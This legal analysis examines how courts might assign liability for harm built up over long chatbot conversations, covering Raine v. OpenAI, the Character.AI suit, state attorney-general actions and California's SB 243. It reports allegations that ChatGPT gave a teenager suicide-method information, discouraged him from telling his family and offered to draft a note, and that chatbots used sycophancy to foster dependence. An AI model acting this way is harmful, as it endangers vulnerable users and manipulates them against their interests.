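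The employee has to show that the harassment was unwelcome, was based on race, sex or another protected characteristic, and was severe or pervasive enough to change her working conditions. Judges weigh how frequent and serious the incidents were, whether they were threatening or humiliating, and whether they interfered with her work. This test is effectively a conversation-level score, and it avoids relying on either the worst incident or the number of incidents alone.

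The comparison with a chatbot fails because harassment must be unwelcome and discriminatory. The office manager welcomed every reply, and a chatbot that encourages all its users equally isn't discriminating against any of them. The rule about employers applies more easily. An employer can be liable for harassment by an employee's co-workers if it knew or should have known about the pattern and didn't act, even if no manager intended the harassment.

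Section 76 of the UK's Serious Crime Act 2015, which applies in England and Wales, makes a pattern of behaviour a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The prosecution has to prove four things:

1. The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved towards the victim in a controlling or coercive way.
2. The two were "personally connected", for example as partners, former partners or relatives.
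3. The behaviour made the victim fear violence at least twice, or caused serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily life.
4. The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would have such an effect.

Checking a partner's phone or managing her money may be lawful on any given day, but a year of both can be part of an offence. The law doesn't require an intention to cause the serious effect. It is enough that the person "ought to have known" of it, meaning that a reasonable person with the same information would have known. Intention does matter to whether the behaviour counts as controlling, because government guidance describes controlling behaviour as acts designed to make someone subordinate or dependent, for instance by isolating her from sources of support.

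A chatbot is not a legal person, and people disagree about whether it can design anything. Its developer is a legal person but has no family tie to the user, and it set a policy for millions of people rather than waging a campaign against one. The developer's knowledge is also hard to classify, because its servers may hold every message, which in one sense gives it all the information a reasonable person would need, but perhaps no employee has read them.

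### From the reply to the product

People who sue chatbot makers mostly rely on two older kinds of claim. To prove negligence, they have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury as a result. Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, only that a defect in the product caused the injury. The details vary between American states, and California's rules matter most here because the largest group of cases is in San Francisco.

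California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater.

If the office manager complained about the seven replies she received, the developer could probably defend each one successfully. In a design claim, she would instead compare the chatbot with a safer version the developer could have built, such as one that returns to unanswered questions before helping with an irreversible step. She wouldn't need to say which reply should have contained the warning. This is the legal counterpart of judging the policy that produced the replies, but she would still have to prove that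 the safer version would have made a difference to her.

Strict product liability applies only to products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically regarded software as a service. OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service too, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the judge agrees, strict product liability will not apply, but negligence claims could continue.

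Treating a chatbot as a service could create new duties. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a suit filed in March 2026 in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when someone used it to represent themselves in court.

### What "substantial factor" means

In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. Jurors ask whether a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed, and a remote or trivial contribution doesn't count. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old who drowned, the state's Supreme Court rejected an older instruction on "proximate cause", partly because it could lead jurors to focus on whatever came last, which in a conversation would be the final reply.

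The substantial-factor rule still includes a but-for test. Conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, although courts make an exception when several independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. If one company's product wrote fifteen encouraging replies when twelve would have been enough, the extra replies need not cause a court much difficulty, because the plaintiff can compare that product with a safer one.

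The same difficulty arises when several companies may have contributed to the harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the same court considered a man who had breathed asbestos from many products, and nobody could say which fibres had started his cancer. The court allowed plaintiffs to prove causation by showing that a defendant's product was a substantial factor in adding to the total dose, and so to the risk. A user who had consulted two chatbots might make a similar argument, but decades of medical research had established that asbestos causes cancer and that the risk rises with dose. No comparable research links encouraging replies to harm.

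A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that causation is more likely than not. If a court accepted statistics alone, the lower limit of 71% from the earlier two-reply example would be enough, but the one in six from the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots would not. Some American courts look for studies in which exposure at least doubles the risk, since doubling means about half of the exposed cases would not otherwise have happened. A plaintiff with weaker statistical evidence needs facts about the individual, such as dated messages showing that she changed after the conversations began.

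### When someone else acts last

Suicide and violent crime add another obstacle because a person makes the final decision. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate suicide as an intervening cause that relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability. Exceptions include hospitals and jails that had the person in their care, and defendants whose wrongdoing produced an impulse the person couldn't control. A later crime also doesn't relieve a defendant of liability if the risk of that crime made the defendant's earlier conduct careless.

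A human adviser's legal responsibility can depend on their relationship with the person they advise. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a California church whose pastors had counselled their son before he died by suicide. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer him to professional help. A chatbot developer could cite that decision in its defence. Families could answer that their complaint concerns a mass-market product that encouraged the user, not just a missing referral.

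The second case, *Commonwealth v. Carter*, was a criminal prosecution in Massachusetts. Michelle Carter, aged 17, had urged her boyfriend towards suicide in a long series of messages. The trial judge considered him the cause of his own actions until he broke off the attempt. The judge convicted her of manslaughter in 2017 because she then told him to resume it and failed to get help. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Although the judge had read the whole course of conversation, the finding of guilt depended on one identifiable moment, so the same reasoning would be hard to apply to harm that has no such moment.

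### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after the death of their son Adam. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, set out the case in the *First Amended Complaint*. The next four paragraphs report allegations, except where marked as comment.

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and empty. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. When he called life meaningless, it told him which schools of philosophy his view resembled and asked what still mattered to him. His chats increased from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

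A reviewer might well approve those early replies, but no reviewer would approve some of the later ones, in which ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family discover his intentions and offered to draft a note. *Raine* therefore involves both harm that built up over many replies and replies that were plainly objectionable, so a verdict for the parents wouldn't by itself establish that a company is liable when every reply is acceptable.

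Edelson PC, the law firm representing Adam's family, argues that over the whole conversation, memory, humanlike language, flattery and constant invitations to continue had the "cumulative effect" of replacing human relationships. The firm also argues that OpenAI had the evidence and didn't use it. OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and could have examined patterns across sessions, but it never ended a conversation. The software rated an image he uploaded on his last night at 0% risk, despite months of earlier warning signs. The firm blames ChatGPT's failure to act on the accumulated signs on an instruction to assume good intentions.

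They also argue that OpenAI's main fault was removing, in May 2024, a rule that had made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. They call OpenAI's explanation, that safeguards weaken in long conversations, a "distraction" from this decision, and say ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning even in a first exchange. This argument partly conflicts with the other two, because if the missing rule was the defect, a reviewer could have detected it in a single reply, and the length of the conversation matters less.

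The complaint's strongest evidence about testing comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on instructions for self-harm in tests with one prompt, but 73.5% in tests with several turns. The second set of tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. The drop still undermines any claim that a perfect score on single prompts showed GPT-4o was safe in ordinary use.

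The complaint's main injury claims rest on different alternatives to what happened:

| Claim | What the Raines say was wrong | What they say should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI rushed its safety tests and told ChatGPT to keep talking about suicide | A careful company would have tested for longer and kept the old rule |
| Design defect | Features encouraged dependence, and nothing stopped dangerous conversations | The product would have ended them automatically, as it did with requests for copyrighted text |
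| Failure to warn | Nobody told families about dependence or unreliable safeguards | His parents would have supervised or prevented his use, and he would have trusted it less |

Proving the claim in one row doesn't prove the claim in another. For example, a jury could believe that an automatic cut-off would have saved Adam but doubt that a printed warning would have changed anything.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Its answer of 25 November 2025 relies on the chat history as much as the complaint does. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly sought help from people around him, and that he reported having had suicidal thoughts for years. According to Asianet Newsable,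 the company says he ignored the chatbot's advice to seek help.

Even if ChatGPT made a hundred referrals over months of heavy use, other replies could have undone them. Besides the total, a jury would need to know when the referrals came, what ChatGPT wrote next, and whether they became rarer as the danger grew.

OpenAI also argues that the harm resulted, at least in part, from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's terms prohibited users from seeking advice about self-harm and told them not to treat the output as their only source of truth. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will have difficulty showing this, because it had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond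 to users who mentioned suicide. Less extreme misuse may still reduce the damages.

In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI for joint handling. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists both *Raine* and the suit by Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question. No reported verdict or ruling had decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, or whether a chatbot caused the alleged harm in any of the other suits discussed here.

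### Garcia, the Florida shooting and the states

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, never reached trial, but it produced the most important ruling so far. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot playing a television character had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and encouraged his death. Character Technologies argued, as quoted in the slide deck *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech, that Character.AI was a service, and that the company owed no recognised legal duty.

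Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue, including wrongful death, but dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Of all the claims, that one depended most on intention. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the decision as extending to chatbots an approach courts had already used for social media, examining a product's function and design.

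The judge treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect, while a single cruel sentence is clearly expression. Sycophancy could count as either, because it results from training but users encounter it only as words. How courts classify it may decide whether design-defect law can cover accumulated harm at all.

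A court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Character.AI caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, but a settlement doesn't establish causation either. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

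In the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The alleged victim took no part in the conversation. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

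Since 1976, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person a patient seriously threatens. But a Florida appeals court refused to adopt that rule, and OpenAI isn't a therapist. The company's argument about knowledge would be weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had reviewed and banned the attacker's account months earlier.

One man's conversations can also lead to two separate causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). The same log could support one claim and not the other. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, the federal judge declined to pause the federal suit, partly because he doubted that the state suit would resolve everything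 in it.

Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida filed its own. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to keep users engaged and make them dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. The harms they cite include suicide, violence and delusions, but also poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking.

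These suits largely avoid the hardest causal question, which is whether a conversation caused a particular death. An attorney general can generally act against a deceptive claim without proving that it injured a specific person, so the states may be able to rely on what the product tended to do and what OpenAI told the public about it. A win would show that OpenAI misled consumers, but it would not settle the causal question.

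The most comparable verdicts come from social media cases. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These verdicts show that jurors can hold a company responsible for the effects of prolonged use, but they don't bind the judges in the chatbot cases. A chatbot company can't blame other users for what its own model writes, which helps plaintiffs, but each user has a different conversation, which makes it harder to prove many users' claims with the same evidence.

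### Dividing responsibility

The developer is the strongest candidate for responsibility when effects appear across many users. It decides how the model is trained, and it can test alternatives and compare thousands of conversations, while each user sees only their own. It can also spread the cost of compensation across its customers. The main argument against heavy liability is that developers might respond by making chatbots refuse any conversation about distress, which would hurt people who benefit from those conversations. A developer also knows little about the rest of a user's life. Both points favor requiring reasonable precautions over making developers pay for every bad outcome.

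A **deployer**, meaning a company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model, may write the system prompt, choose the audience and decide what the memory keeps. It should be held responsible for harm caused by those choices, such as marketing a romantic companion to teenagers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered an airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him false information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the case concerned one false statement, so it offers little guidance on replies that are all accurate.

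Users make choices too, and an adult who ignores repeated advice or disguises a request to get around a safeguard bears some responsibility for the result. That argument is much weaker for a child, someone in a psychotic episode, or a user who could not have known that the chatbot was telling her what she wanted to hear. Developers can also anticipate that users will push back until a chatbot agrees, because this behaviour is common.

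**Other people** may have missed warning signs. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* refers to trusted people who allegedly didn't respond to Adam. American law seldom requires bystanders to rescue anyone, though parents and clinicians have their own duties. Their failures may reduce the developer's share of responsibility without removing it. Families can reply that they couldn't respond to a conversation they couldn't see, particularly if the chatbot had discouraged the user from telling them.

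California juries can divide fault by percentage. Suppose a jury in a negligence case finds $1 million in economic damages and $1 million for suffering, and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 10% to the deployer and 30% to the user. The user's share reduces each sum to $700,000. The developer owes $600,000 for suffering and the deployer $100,000, but the user can collect the whole $700,000 of economic damages from either company. The developer might therefore pay $1.3 million of the $1.4 million and then try to recover part of it from the deployer (author's calculation).

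These percentages reflect how badly the parties behaved as well as how much they contributed, so they do not measure causation. A company that ignored its own alarms may receive a larger share than one that had none, even if their chatbots wrote the same replies.

A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

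### Statutes that set duties over time

Lawsuits decide responsibility after someone has been hurt. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, sets duties in advance for operators of companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. An operator must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

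A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. She still has to show that the violation caused her injury, but she doesn't have to persuade a court that the duty exists. New York has a similar law, which requires that users of any age be reminded at least every three hours of continuing use that the companion isn't human.

The three-hour rule depends only on the length of the conversation, so an operator can break it even if every reply is harmless. It is also easy to check. But a timer can't distinguish a teenager writing a long story from one who is becoming deluded, and someone who talks for two hours every night may never see a reminder. Neither statute requires operators to check whether a user's beliefs or plans are becoming more extreme.

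The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. In technically complex cases, a court may presume a causal link if the claimant shows that the link is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they would not cover the conversations in the current American suits.

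None of this would help the office manager much. She lost a salary and her savings, and American product liability and negligence law generally doesn't compensate financial losses without physical injury or property damage. The European directive doesn't cover them either. A claim for negligent misrepresentation can cover financial loss, but it needs a false statement, and the chatbot gave her correct arithmetic and marked the assumption. Her best prospect might be a consumer protection claim that the developer advertised the chatbot as more reliable than it was. She would have to show that the advertising, and not just the conversation, led to her loss.
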